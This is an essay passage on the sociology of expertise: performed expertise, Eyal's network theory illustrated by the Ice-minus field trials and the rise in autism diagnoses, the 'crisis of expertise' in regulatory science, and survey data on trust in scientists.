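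Doctors hang their diplomas on the wall, but people whose standing as experts comes from having been patients may play down formal recognition, probably because they risk losing that standing if they resemble the staff. Kirkegaard accepts that this arrangement has opened up the production of knowledge, but she also finds growing uncertainty about which experts in mental health care are reliable and accountable.

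Fully credentialed professionals also hold back sometimes. Carr's *Working the Difference* (2023) is about motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which practitioners avoid lecturing and try to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing. Part of the counsellor's skill is directing the conversation without seeming to.

Even people with an official title have to perform as experts. Van Braak and Huiskes (2022), in *'Doing being an expert'*, analysed discussions between Dutch trainee general practitioners and their teachers about the trainees' experiences. The study found that although the institution has already made the teachers the experts, teachers and trainees still have to establish that status together, turn by turn, in the conversation.

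People who sell advice without a licence have to work harder to come across as experts. Chong and Bourgoin (2020), in *Communicating Credibility by Expert Service Workers*, interviewed reviewers of new fiction and management consultants. No professional body certifies reviewers, and scholars call consultants "quasi-professionals" at most. Both groups try to show the audience how they reached a judgement, and to put some distance between themselves and the judgement so that it sounds like more than one person's opinion. The study relies largely on what its subjects said, so it is better on the tactics people know they use than on those that Goodwin could find only by replaying a tape.

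### Whether the advice is any good

Carr's approach explains how a person can gain or lose authority in an afternoon, and Turner's does not. Two toxicologists with the same degree and employer may leave a hearing with very different standing. Turner's typology would classify them together because they have the same audience. The explanation has to come from what they said, what they pointed at, and who had the chance to answer.

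It does not show whether King was about to get up. Robert Evans objects to work of this kind in general. He argues that if sociologists study only how people attribute expert status, they give up on understanding what expertise is and risk erasing the idea altogether. He thinks expertise is real and unequally distributed. His objection doesn't quite fit Carr, because socialisation in her account gives people real familiarity with things. Sue did learn where to put the tape measure. But an astrologer's apprentice also becomes familiar with a class of objects, learns to talk about them, acquires the right to judge other people's charts, and may end up with a certificate and a reputation for having the gift. She goes through all four processes, and nothing in them distinguishes her from Sue.

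This approach does not set out to distinguish real expertise from apparent expertise. Chong and Bourgoin say they do not wish to judge whether what critics and consultants offer is "really" expertise. This applies the symmetry rule to the study of conversation, and it is a reasonable way to work. But a reader may mistake the decision not to judge for a finding that there is no difference. Carr's view that expertise is something people do rather than possess makes this mistake easy, because if knowledge is not a thing in the expert's head, there may seem to be nothing for the expert to be right or wrong about. Yet people can do things well or badly. A surgeon's performance includes the stitches as well as the bedside manner, and the quality of the stitches affects whether the wound heals.

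When archaeologists think a dark stain marks where a house post once stood, they draw a line round it with a trowel. Goodwin compares this line with the white outline round King's body that was shown in court, and both do direct other people's eyes. But archaeologists can then dig through the stain to see whether it goes down into the ground in the shape of a post. The jurors could replay the tape as often as they liked, but that couldn't tell them what the rise in King's body meant. They had two ways of seeing it and no further test, so the quality of the performance mattered a great deal. A legislator listening to rival witnesses on AI catastrophe has no tape to examine, and so has even less to go on.

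Many ordinary audiences are better placed to judge expertise because they can see results. In a workplace study described in the magazine Communication Currents, employees regarded colleagues as experts if they could find a lost document or an old email when somebody needed it. Missing information that later turned out to matter counted against a person. These employees were judging a performance, as Carr would expect, but it is hard to appear to find a document without producing it.

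## What is a network of expertise?

Eyal's *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013) treats expertise as a network of linked people, devices, concepts and institutional arrangements that lets someone do a task. The expert is only the most visible person in it. For example, the colleague who can always find the lost email depends on the people who keep the mail server running, whoever wrote the search function, and a sender who chose a sensible subject line. If the company changes its system and loses the archive, she will find nothing, although she is as clever as before.

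Three researchers in Montreal, Alberto Cambrosio, Camille Limoges and Eric Hoffman, put forward an earlier version of the idea in *Expertise as a Network* (1992). They were studying an American dispute over whether scientists could release genetically engineered organisms outdoors.

### A bacterium in a strawberry field

In September 1982 the biologists Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked permission to spray potato plants with a bacterium known as Ice minus. They had deleted one of its genes, which codes for a protein that helps ice crystals form on leaves, so plants coated with the altered bacterium should survive a slightly harder frost. The request went to a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *Les risques associés au largage dans l’environnement d’organismes génétiquement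 modifiés* (Limoges, Anderson and colleagues, 1993) traces what happened next.

The committee's experience was in keeping altered organisms inside laboratories. Its rules had banned every release until April 1982, when a revision allowed releases case by case. The NIH delayed the Berkeley plan, partly because of doubts about how the bacterium might affect the climate, and approved it in June 1983 after the committee backed it unanimously. In September several campaign groups sued, arguing that the NIH had skipped the legally required environmental assessment and lacked both the competence and the methods to make one. Nine scientists, including the eminent ecologist Eugene Odum, signed statements supporting the groups.

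The complaint about competence had some merit. Molecular biologists could say exactly which gene was missing, but not, from that alone, whether the bacteria would spread to the next farm. Ecologists studied such questions, using other methods. In May 1984 a judge barred the NIH from approving releases. The order did not cover private companies, and two weeks later the committee recommended an almost identical trial by Advanced Genetic Sciences, a firm that was to help fund the Berkeley project. The firm wanted to spray the same bacterium on a strawberry plot of a fifth of a hectare. This time the committee carefully explained its reasons, chiefly that similar bacteria already lived in the wild.

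In October 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency claimed jurisdiction under the laws on pesticides and toxic substances, and demanded 90 days' notice of any such trial. When Monsanto proposed to release a different altered bacterium to protect maize, the agency asked for more laboratory tests of whether it would poison species other than the pests. The agency gave Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit in November 1985. Residents of Monterey County, where the company planned its trial, learned of it from the media the next month, and many reasoned that somebody would have told them earlier if it were harmless. Strawberry growers worried about losing customers. Advanced Genetic Sciences offered to postpone and move the trial, and sprayed its strawberries in another part of California in April 1987.

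By then, assessing a release took molecular biologists, ecologists, toxicity tests on other species, a statute, an agency that could issue permits, and a way of dealing with the neighbours. Most of these existed in 1982, but nobody had connected them, so the NIH could not have got a finished answer by picking a better expert. Cambrosio, Limoges and Hoffman held that the expertise in this case took shape during the dispute, whereas people usually imagine that experts arrive with their knowledge ready and apply it. Regulators often face tasks like this, from new drugs in the 1960s to the testing of AI systems now.

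Limoges and colleagues similarly describe the public as an artefact that the competing parties constructed in the gaps between agencies. This is plausible for the campaign groups, which presented themselves as the public's spokesmen, but less so for the strawberry growers, who had a crop to sell before anybody claimed to speak for them.

### Controlling a task and being able to do it

Eyal starts from the question of jurisdiction, or who controls a task, which Freidson, Larson and Abbott had asked. He adds a second question, what it takes to do the task better and faster, and argues that answering one does not answer the other. He reserves "experts" for the first question and "expertise" for the second. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency won control over field trials in 1984 by citing two statutes, but it still didn't know what happens to bacteria in a strawberry field, and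 it asked for further tests to try to find out.

Eyal wants to avoid two common ways of describing expertise. The first treats it as a status that an audience attributes to someone, but meteorologists' forecasts can still come true after the public stops believing them. The second treats it as a skill that a person has, which is roughly the position of Collins and Evans, with whom Eyal has a long-running dispute. Eyal accepts that forecasters are skilled, but a skilled forecaster with no instruments and no radio could do little more than look at the sky.

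A weather forecast illustrates the parts of a network of expertise. The list below combines Eyal's 2013 definition with one he and Grace Pok published in 2011.

| Part of the network | In weather forecasting |
|---|---|
| People whom others let speak as experts | The forecaster on television |
| People who help to produce the knowledge but do not speak for it | Ships' crews who report the wind; technicians who release balloons |
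| Devices | Satellites, buoys, computers |
| Concepts | The "front", which Norwegian meteorologists introduced after the First World War |
| Institutional and spatial arrangements | An agreement among national weather services to release balloons at the same hours and share the readings |
| The object of the knowledge | The atmosphere, in the form of measurements at fixed points |
| Listeners | Pilots, farmers, people planning a wedding |
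| What the network leaves out by definition | Almanacs, aching knees |

Eyal and Pok also include what they call translations, the adjustments that let these parties work together even though they want different things. A ship's captain, for example, sends in readings because he wants storm warnings.

### Black-boxing

A forecast needs all this, yet viewers see a man who knows about the weather. Eyal explains this using the French sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of black-boxing. When technical work runs smoothly, people notice only what goes in and what comes out. The better a network works, the more its results look like the skill of the person at the end of it.

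People can make the same mistake about a failure. On 15 October 1987 Michael Fish, a BBC forecaster, told viewers that a woman had rung to say a hurricane was on the way, and assured them there wasn't. That night a storm killed 18 people in England, and Fish has been famous for the remark ever since. But most of what needed repair was in parts of the forecasting system that viewers never saw. The Meteorological Office's inquiry recommended better observations from ships, aircraft, buoys and satellites over the sea to the south and west of Britain, and led to changes in the computer models and in the training of forecasters.

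Carr's naturalisation ends in the same place, but it depends on how the expert talks, whereas black-boxing happens because the thing works.

The individual still makes a difference. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to send in a video of themselves doing the same stomach operation, and had other surgeons rate the videos without knowing who was operating. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5 per cent had complications, compared with 5.2 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. But Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who worked at more than one hospital, and found that surgeons who had recently done more operations at one hospital got better results there but not at the others. Presumably part of what they had learned was how to work with a particular team and its equipment.

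So surgeons do have manual skill, and some of it doesn't transfer to other settings. Eyal's theory easily accommodates the second finding but helps less with the first, since two surgeons with the same equipment and equally good teams can still differ greatly in how well they sew.

### How knowledge becomes abstract

Abbott thought abstract knowledge helped a profession most in disputes over jurisdiction. A psychiatrist with a general theory of the mind can claim that grief, drinking and bad marriages are all cases of what she treats, but someone with only practical remedies cannot. Eyal accepts that abstraction matters but thinks sociologists left it unexplained. He asks what people do to turn something they have seen into a general statement.

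His answer follows Latour, who in the 1990s wrote about an expedition to the edge of the Amazon forest. The scientists wanted to know whether the forest was advancing into the savannah or retreating from it. They marked out the ground, took soil at measured depths and put each lump into a cardboard cube in a tray, so the tray became a miniature of the ground they had sampled. They matched the colour of each lump to a patch in a Munsell chart, as Goodwin's archaeology students did, and wrote down the patch's number. They drew a diagram from the tray for a report that people in Paris could read.

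At every step the scientists lost something, such as the smell of the soil, and gained something they could carry, compare or print. Because they had labelled everything, a sceptical reader could in principle trace the report back to the diagram, the diagram to the cube, and the cube to a place in the forest. On this view, abstract knowledge comes at the far end of a chain of recorded steps, and it matters most that somebody can still trace the chain back to the original observations.

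The chain connecting a theory to its cases can break, as it did in *The Empty Fortress* (1967) by Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a residential school in Chicago. Autism is a condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, usually together with a strong need for sameness. Bettelheim described it as a child's withdrawal from parents who wished the child did not exist. He reported good outcomes for many of his pupils, but readers had only his word for how he had diagnosed them and judged their progress, with no record that would let another psychiatrist check either. His theory was nonetheless highly abstract and had a large audience for years.

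A chain can be traceable and still lead to a false conclusion. Anyone with the time of birth and an astronomical table can check where an astrologer's chart places the planets. But they can't check the astrologer's step from the chart to the client's marriage, because nobody recorded anything that connects the two. Tracing the chain still helps a critic find the link to challenge.

### Two kinds of power

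Sociologists of the professions explain experts' power by monopoly, which means that nobody else may do the work, and autonomy, which means that nobody outside the group may judge how they do it. Eyal contrasts these with two sources of power in a network of expertise, generosity and co-production. The idea of generosity comes from Nikolas Rose, a British sociologist who studied psychology. Rose noticed that psychologists had spread their influence largely by giving their tests and vocabulary away to teachers, managers, army officers and social workers. Much of this influence did not require a psychologist to be present.

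Virginia Apgar's score for newborns is an example of generosity. Apgar, an anaesthetist in New York, published it in 1953. One minute after birth, whoever is present scores the baby from nought to two on each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. A midwife can learn the method in an afternoon and needs nobody's permission to use it. If Apgar had kept the scoring for anaesthetists, she would have had a monopoly on it, but few hospitals would have used it.

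Co-production means that the people who receive expert help do part of the work. A diabetes clinic relies on patients to prick their fingers several times a day and write down the results, because the doctors see them for only a few minutes every few months. This gives the patients some influence, since they can do it badly or stop.

The two kinds of power can conflict. A profession that shares its methods may no longer be able to tell people how to use them, but if it guards them, it may lose the task to a rival that shares its own.

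### The rise in autism

Eyal's main evidence is the puzzling rise in estimated autism rates. In 1989 the usual estimate was that 1 child in 2,500 had autism. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the figure at 1 in 88, about 28 times as high.

He begins by asking why autism had been so rare. Leo Kanner, a child psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, first described it as a distinct condition in 1943, based on eleven children. Kanner had recognition as one of the best-known child psychiatrists in the world, and other doctors sent him children from several continents. Yet in the late 1950s he counted fewer than 150 true cases in 19 years. He used a narrow definition and turned down most of the children colleagues sent him as autistic.

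The children also had to reach Kanner. The parents in his first paper were mostly educated professionals who wrote things down. The father of Donald Triplett, Kanner's first patient, sent him a 33-page typed letter. A child with the same behaviour and poorer parents would probably have seen a local doctor, who would have called him feeble-minded and advised the family to put him in an institution. One of the eleven children in the paper, a girl Kanner called Virginia, was living in a state school for the feeble-minded when he saw her. Staff there had little reason to look for autism among hundreds of residents, since a different label would not have changed a child's care.

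Eyal argues that autism was rare because the network for recognising it consisted of little more than one clinic and the families who could reach it.

#### The children come home

The number of people in American public institutions for what doctors then called mental retardation peaked at nearly 195,000 in 1967 and fell for decades. Reporters filmed the filth in some of them, courts ordered improvements, and parents became less willing to send their children there. A 1975 federal law required public schools to educate disabled children, many of whom they had previously turned away.

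Children who would once have been sent to institutions were now at home and at school. Their parents needed someone to teach the children to speak, use a toilet or stop hitting themselves. Psychologists, speech therapists and special teachers did this work, in settings where adults watched the children closely and compared them with one another. Whether a child was autistic or mentally retarded now mattered because it affected how the child was taught. Eyal treats the closing of the institutions as the condition for everything that followed, though nobody closed them with autism in mind.

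#### Parents and therapists

Bernard Rimland, a psychologist who worked for the US Navy, had an autistic son. In *Infantile Autism* (1964), he argued that autism had a biological cause and that psychiatrists had been wrong to blame cold parents. Kanner wrote the foreword. The book included a checklist for parents to fill in about their own child, and Rimland later scored the forms they posted to him. The checklist allowed parents to supply data about their children, whereas psychiatrists of Bettelheim's persuasion regarded a mother's account of her child as a symptom of what was wrong with her. It also made it possible to trace a score back to a parent's answer about what the child did.

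In 1965 Rimland helped found the National Society for Autistic Children. Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of its allies. He broke skills into small steps and rewarded the child for each one, though his early methods also included slaps and electric shocks. In 1973 Lovaas and his colleagues reported that children whose parents had learned the method kept their gains or improved further after treatment ended, while children who went to institutions lost them. Because the treatment needed parents, Lovaas trained them, and in 1981 he published a manual that any family could buy. In this story, his work with parents is the clearest case of what Eyal means by generosity and co-production. The therapists gained influence by teaching their method to people without a licence, and the parents did much of the therapy.

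Meanwhile the definition of autism widened. Lorna Wing, a London psychiatrist who also had an autistic daughter, found in a 1979 survey with Judith Gould that many children had related difficulties without fitting Kanner's description. She later argued that autism was a spectrum. The American psychiatric manual loosened its criteria in 1987 and added Asperger's disorder in 1994. Congress made autism its own category in special education in 1990, so a diagnosis now brought services. More diagnoses meant more parents in the societies, more customers for the therapists and more pressure for services.

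#### Why Eyal rejects both of the usual explanations

A naturalist explanation of the rise in autism diagnoses treats autism as a fixed thing. Either more children have it now, perhaps because of some toxin, or the same proportion always had it and doctors have become better at seeing it. Eyal objects that what doctors were looking for changed. Kanner, who defined autism, would have refused the diagnosis to many of the children who have it today, and he could hardly have done so through ignorance of the condition.

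A constructionist explanation attributes the rise in autism diagnoses to doctors moving the label from one group of children to another, or extending it to children whom nobody used to think ill. Eyal accepts that many children who would once have been diagnosed with mental retardation are now diagnosed with autism, but he thinks this is part of what needs explaining. Somebody had to have a use for the new label and a way of applying it that others would accept. The label also brought treatment that changed the children. A boy who spends thirty hours a week learning to speak grows up differently from a boy on a locked ward, and doctors who see the first boy at fifteen will have a different idea of what autism is.

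It also fits badly to say that some profession enlarged its territory, the explanation that came most naturally to sociologists of professions. Psychiatrists had the strongest formal claim to autism, but much of the impetus came from parents and from therapists who ranked below psychiatrists.

#### What later research adds

The CDC's latest estimate, published in April 2025, is that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds had autism in 2022. The rate varied from about 1 in 103 in Laredo, Texas, to about 1 in 19 at the Californian site, where a local programme had trained hundreds of paediatricians to screen children early. This fivefold difference is hard to explain by biology alone, but is roughly what one would expect if the rate depends on how much of the network of expertise a place has.

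Research in Scandinavia supports this. Stefan Hansen and colleagues (2015) estimated that two changes in record-keeping accounted for 60 per cent of the rise in autism diagnoses among Danish children born between 1980 and 1991. Denmark adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and its national register began to include outpatients in 1995. In Sweden, Sebastian Lundström and colleagues (2015) compared parents' descriptions of nearly 20,000 twins born over ten years. The proportion of children with autistic symptoms stayed level while the number of registered diagnoses rose.

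These studies support one part of Eyal's account, the view he shares with many epidemiologists that a large share of the rise comes from changes in diagnosis. There may also have been some real increase, since 40 per cent of the Danish rise remained unexplained, and older parents and the survival of very premature babies probably account for a little of it.

They do not test Eyal's distinctive claim that closing the institutions started the rise. A CDC study by Michelle Hughes and colleagues (2023) raises some difficulty for it. They separated children with profound autism, meaning those who speak very little or have an IQ below 50, from other autistic children. Between 2000 and 2016 the profound group grew from 2.7 to 4.6 per thousand eight-year-olds, and the others from 3.9 to 14.3. Most of the new cases were therefore children whom few doctors in 1960 would have sent to an institution.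 Eyal can reply that a network, once it exists, keeps extending to milder cases. That seems right, but then the closures explain the beginning of the rise much better than its later and larger part.

The spread of a network is also poor evidence that its methods work. In 1987 Lovaas reported that 9 of 19 children who had intensive therapy reached normal schooling and IQ, against 1 of 40 in the comparison groups, but he had not assigned the children at random. A small randomised trial by Tristram Smith and colleagues in 2000 found benefits for IQ and language but none for everyday living skills, and far fewer children made striking recoveries. By then parents had been demanding the therapy from school districts for years.

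### Who gets credit for knowing

Critics in communication studies welcome much of this theory but object to how cleanly Eyal separates expertise from experts. They argue that audiences value knowledge partly by the kind of person they associate with it, and that these judgements depend heavily on gender, race and social rank. Doctors rose above nurses and midwives, and accountants above bookkeepers, partly by presenting their work as men's work. An analyst who replaces the expert with a network of instruments and arrangements misses these judgements, which helped decide what knowledge people called expertise.

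Airline pilots are the critics' best example. In the 1920s the American public knew pilots mainly as stuntmen at air shows. Airlines dressed them as ships' officers, with stripes, so that nervous passengers would see flying as technical work done by responsible men. They also kept out anyone who didn't fit this image. Helen Richey became a co-pilot for Central Airlines in 1934 and resigned within a year, after the pilots' union refused to admit her. Continental Airlines hired Marlon Green, a Black former Air Force pilot, only after the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1963.

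The critics find the same omission in Eyal's study of autism. Mothers did most of the watching, recording and teaching on which the new network depended, and psychiatrists had spent twenty years blaming them for the condition. Eyal describes this work without treating the mothers' sex as a reason others discounted it. It may also have mattered that Rimland, the parent who finally got a hearing, was a man with a doctorate. His book was careful and his argument was mostly right, so we can't tell how much of his reception he owed to his work and how much to his sex and credentials.

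Eyal can easily fit all this into his theory, since the list he drew up with Pok already includes what a network leaves out. The critics answer that he and his colleagues rarely use the list for this purpose, and they want to add the relation between experts and the social ranking of people as a separate part of every network. This amendment seems reasonable, because it doesn't weaken the theory and would make analysts look at something they have tended to overlook.

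The critics also make a claim that is harder to assess: who practises a skill affects whether the skill passes its tests, as well as whether people admire it. For example, engineers designed cockpits around men's measurements, so a shorter woman might be unable to reach a pedal or see over the panel. She would then do worse on a test that seems fair, such as landing safely, because of the cockpit's design.

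## Why are experts relied on more and trusted less?

The network theory explains how experts get a task done. In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Eyal (2019) asks why people who depend on these networks every day distrust the experts who speak for the networks. He argues that the dependence and the distrust have the same source. Governments rely on experts to justify decisions that expert knowledge cannot fully settle, and the people affected by those decisions notice that the knowledge falls short.

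One of Eyal's examples is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In the 1970s, more than 80 per cent of Americans told pollsters they had confidence in it. By 2006, two years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, the figure was 36 per cent. Eyal thinks it very likely that most of the doubters kept taking FDA-approved pills, and he wonders whether their poll answers or their continued use of the pills better measures their trust.

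The historian Richard Hofstadter saw a similar pattern in 1962, when he argued that Americans' hostility to intellectuals was a sign of intellectuals' growing prominence. He attributed much of the hostility to resentment, but Eyal thinks resentment explains only part of it, because experts have often been wrong. When the British politician Michael Gove said in 2016 that people had "had enough of experts", he was talking about economists, few of whom had foreseen the financial crisis of 2008.

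### Three lanes

Eyal compares science and government to a motorway. Pure research is in the slow lane, because a physicist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment before anyone has to act on it. Law and policy are in the fast lane, because a court has to convict or acquit and a ministry has to permit a pesticide or ban it. Trials can last for years, but a verdict closes the question in a way that a scientific paper doesn't.

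Regulatory science is research done to support a rule or decision. It has to turn findings that researchers may still revise into something an official can enforce. To test a food additive, for example, toxicologists feed a different dose to each group of rats and note the highest dose at which they see no harm. Since the 1950s, regulators have commonly divided that dose by 100 to set an acceptable daily intake, allowing a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

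The number 100 is a convention, and another committee could reasonably have chosen 50 or 200. But once a limit enters a regulation, a manufacturer who ignores it breaks the law. Medical guidelines and bank stress tests also combine convention with authority, as do the safety thresholds that AI companies voluntarily set for their own systems.

Eyal points out that nobody campaigns against solid-state physics. People mostly dispute expertise on subjects like vaccines, pesticides and climate policy, where they gain or lose depending on the threshold experts choose and can see that experts might have chosen a different one. Acceptable exposure levels also usually cover one chemical at a time, so a person exposed to hundreds of chemicals can learn little from them about her own risk.

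Regulators also tend to face questions that no single field covers. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government banned the slaughter and sale of sheep there. Its scientists said the problem would last three weeks. They understood caesium, but not how it behaves in upland soil or what the sheep ate. The farmers expected the problem to last much longer, and they were right. Some sheep still had raised levels six years later, and the government lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne showed that the scientists did better once they listened to the farmers. But Eyal adds that the farmers did not have the answer either. Nobody was an expert on caesium in Cumbrian sheep, because the subject had not existed before, but the government still had to decide whether farmers could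 sell their lambs.

### Cyclamate

The artificial sweetener cyclamate shows how this looks to a shopper. By the end of the 1950s the FDA listed it as generally recognised as safe. In 1969 a laboratory found bladder tumours in rats fed large doses of a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, another sweetener. A 1958 law forbade any additive found to cause cancer in animals at any dose, and over the following year the government removed cyclamate from American food. In the mid-1980s FDA scientists concluded that it probably did not cause cancer after all. A year later the National Academy of Sciences reported its view that cyclamate did not cause cancer by itself but might make other substances more likely to. Eyal summarises this more strongly, as a finding that cyclamate was unsafe when used with saccharin. The American ban remains in force, while the European Union permits cyclamate.

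Most of these steps were defensible when officials took them. Researchers continued to argue about whether tumours in rats at high doses predict tumours in people, but the law required officials to make a yes-or-no decision in 1969. The ban then remained after the evidence had shifted, because reversing it takes a whole new procedure. This made the experts look fickle and the rule inflexible. Eyal asks whether a shopper who followed all this would be irrational to doubt the next announcement about food.

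Scientists usually reply to such stories that other researchers will check the work and correct the errors. This reply has some force for pure research. Physicists took about thirty years to explain the missing solar neutrinos, and nobody was harmed by the wait. The reply is much weaker when a decision is due now. Eyal imagines taking a diabetes drug that is slowly poisoning him, and is not comforted that somebody will discover the mistake after his death. Calls for more research can also serve to delay a decision, as they did over second-hand smoke.

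A tight deadline also exposes how scientists normally work. They rarely repeat a trusted colleague's experiment, and they rely on trained judgement to decide, for instance, what to do about missing data. Both habits save time, and later researchers can in principle catch the mistakes. But to a jury that must soon reach a verdict, these habits can look like carelessness or collusion. The suspicion is sometimes justified. Eyal cites fifty studies of arthritis drugs, none of which found evidence against its sponsor's product. He also cites a project that repeated a hundred well-regarded psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in only 36 per cent of the attempts.

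### From a network to a way of talking

In his 2013 article, Eyal treated expertise as the network that lets someone do a task. In the book, he declines to define it and calls it "a historically specific way of talking". He argues that people talk this way when they can no longer tell who the experts are. The word "expertise" was rare until the 1960s. Between 1955 and 2000, its frequency in print rose by 4,300 per cent, while the frequency of "expert" rose by about 30 per cent.

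The first sustained argument about expertise he found was among American lawyers in the years around the New Deal. Supporters of the new federal agencies wanted judges to defer to an agency as they would to a human expert. Opponents asked what an agency could be an expert in, and even a supporter admitted that one American city had a harness-maker as its health commissioner.

Word counts are weak evidence of a social crisis, since a word can also spread because managers and advertisers like it. The legal debate is better evidence, because lawyers needed the word to argue about a new kind of claimant.

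Eyal still uses the network theory of expertise to explain what a pilot can do, but he denies that it or any other theory can determine whom citizens should believe. He thinks each theory favours some claimants over others, so people who disagree about whom to trust will also disagree about the theory.

### The legitimation crisis

To explain the distrust, Eyal revives the term "legitimation crisis", which dates from the 1970s and is associated with Habermas. In such a crisis, people stop assuming that those who govern them have good reasons for their decisions. He illustrates legitimacy with a driver who waits at a red light although the crossroads is empty. She waits largely from habit, but if she complained, somebody could point to a council vote and a traffic study, with the calculations in an archive. Nearly everyone is content to know that the reasons exist. If she kept asking, the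 council would eventually have to end the argument without seeming to dodge her questions.

Modern governments have taken responsibility for slumps and epidemics that people once attributed to the market or to fate, and they recruited scientists to show that their decisions were technically sound. But when officials use science to settle a political dispute, their opponents find scientists too, and science begins to look partisan. Turner asks whether the public can hold official advisers to account, while Eyal is more concerned with what happens when the advisers' endorsement starts to count against a claim. In 1998 the biotechnology company Monsanto found that British consumers estimated the safety of a genetically modified food fairly reasonably until they heard that the government was satisfied with it. Their confidence then fell sharply. The government had recently mishandled an epidemic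 of "mad cow" disease, which it had told people posed no danger to them.

Eyal sorts the proposed remedies by how many people they would involve in a technical decision and by whether they rely on experienced judgement or on explicit procedures and numbers.

| | Rely on judgement | Rely on procedures and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Few take part** | Collins and Evans would leave technical questions to people with real experience of the subject | Evidence-based medicine ties doctors' decisions to the results of controlled trials |
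| **Many take part** | In the French Muscular Dystrophy Association, parents of patients direct the research | Patients have reserved seats on committees that write medical guidelines |

Each remedy can increase the distrust it was meant to reduce. Experienced people often cannot explain how they know something, so when they exclude others and ask to be believed, they sound the same as an astrologer who claims a gift for reading charts.

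Numerical estimates depend on judgement even when they seem not to, because someone has to choose what to count. An estimate of deaths from a factory depends on whether the analyst counts people or years of life lost, and on how far from the chimney the count extends. When the estimate proves wrong, the analysts have little left to defend it with, because they had claimed that no judgement was involved. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston houses that experts had placed in a zone expected to flood about once a century. Homeowners began to doubt the experts' competence, and some suspected them of colluding with property developers.

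Letting more people into expert debates exposes the uncertainties, which slows the work and helps anyone who profits from doubt, as tobacco companies did. Formal openness can also cause problems. In 2018 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed that the agency use only research with public data, which would have excluded many health studies because the law protects their subjects' privacy. In Britain, health visitors (nurses who call on families with young children) found that a government information campaign about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine made their work harder. Parents felt that officials were steering them and ignoring their right to choose.

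These examples show that every kind of remedy can backfire, but not how often. The French parents' association seems to have worked well. Eyal also says that attacks on experts often fail and that the crisis can weaken itself. His theory is therefore compatible with falling, steady or recovering trust, which makes it hard to test against the figures.

### Has the public turned against knowledge?

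The American political scientist Tom Nichols makes a simpler claim in *The Death of Expertise* (2017). He thinks much of the public knows very little but, because of the internet, believes it knows a lot, and so no longer accepts that anyone knows better. He wants voters to learn more about the issues. Eyal objects that people who learn more can better see the gaps in what they are told, and so may challenge experts more.

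Nichols's explanation works better for the vaccine itself. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study suggesting that it was linked to autism. Other researchers soon refuted him, and he later lost his licence, but vaccination rates still fell and measles returned. Expert opinion never favoured Wakefield, so parents were not reacting to a reversal like those over cyclamate. Interviews from the time show that many feared making a choice they could never forgive themselves for. That explains why they hesitated, but not why one refuted paper influenced them so much. Nichols would say that people seize on whatever confirms their fears, though in Britain they probably found it more in newspapers than on the internet.

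Attacks on experts may also come from ruling elites. Reed and Reed (2022), in *Expert Authority in Crisis*, describe an unwritten contract that gave experts autonomy in return for keeping the public safe, and argue that elites committed to free markets have lost interest in honouring it. They agree with Eyal that attacks on experts come in cycles, but think the present one may be severe enough to threaten the survival of expert authority in its familiar form.

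Recent surveys show little sign of a general revolt against knowledge. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults in October 2025, in which 77 per cent were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. That share fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023 and has since recovered slightly. Scientists rank level with the military and well above business leaders and elected officials. The share of Americans who think government spending on research is worthwhile has risen six points since 2023, to 84 per cent, with Republicans accounting for most of the increase.

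Strong confidence in scientists has fallen more than overall confidence. In the Pew survey, 28 per cent had a great deal of confidence in scientists, down from about four in ten in early 2020. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports a similar split in the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about the scientific community since 1973. The share with at least some confidence stayed above 80 per cent for fifty years, but the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022, along with trust in other civic institutions.

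Eyal distrusts all such figures, partly because the answers offered affect the result. In 2017 Pew gave people no way to say they were undecided, and 76 per cent expressed trust. A German survey that year included an undecided option, and 50 per cent expressed trust while 37 per cent were undecided. Eyal guessed that Americans given the same option would answer much as the Germans had. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) gives a rough check. In May 2026 the polling firm asked 1,000 American adults whether they trusted science and scientists, and allowed a neutral answer. 68 per cent agreed and 19 per cent chose the neutral answer. The wording differs from Pew's, but the result suggests that Eyal was right that a neutral option lowers reported trust, though he overestimated by how much.

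Confidence in scientists divides most sharply by party. Among Republicans, it fell from 85 per cent in April 2020 to 63 per cent in December 2021, and Kennedy and Kikuchi put it at 65 per cent now. Among Democrats, it has barely moved and stands at 90 per cent. The pandemic made the difficulties of regulatory science especially visible, because officials had to issue rules on distancing and vaccination before the evidence was in. But both parties lived through the same rules and the same changes of advice, so those difficulties cannot by themselves explain why confidence fell sharply only among Republicans.

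Ignorance does not explain the distrust either. Among Democrats, 56 per cent of college graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37 per cent of those without a degree. Among Republicans the figures are 15 and 13 per cent, so a degree makes almost no difference. Before the pandemic, Eyal had observed that doubting science was becoming part of what it meant to be an American conservative. He found no such general rule in Europe, where people on the left tend to distrust scientists who work on pesticides and genetically modified crops, and people on the right tend to distrust climate scientists.

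## If recognition makes experts, can an audience be wrong about them?

Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply during the pandemic. The constitutive claim holds that being an expert consists in being recognized as one. If the polls measured that recognition, the claim implies that many American scientists became less expert, at least for Republicans, in under two years. Yet they had the same training and laboratories, and they knew far more about the virus than when it appeared.

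Philosophers who reject the constitutive claim give three arguments of unequal strength, based on error, rival audiences and circularity.

### The argument from error

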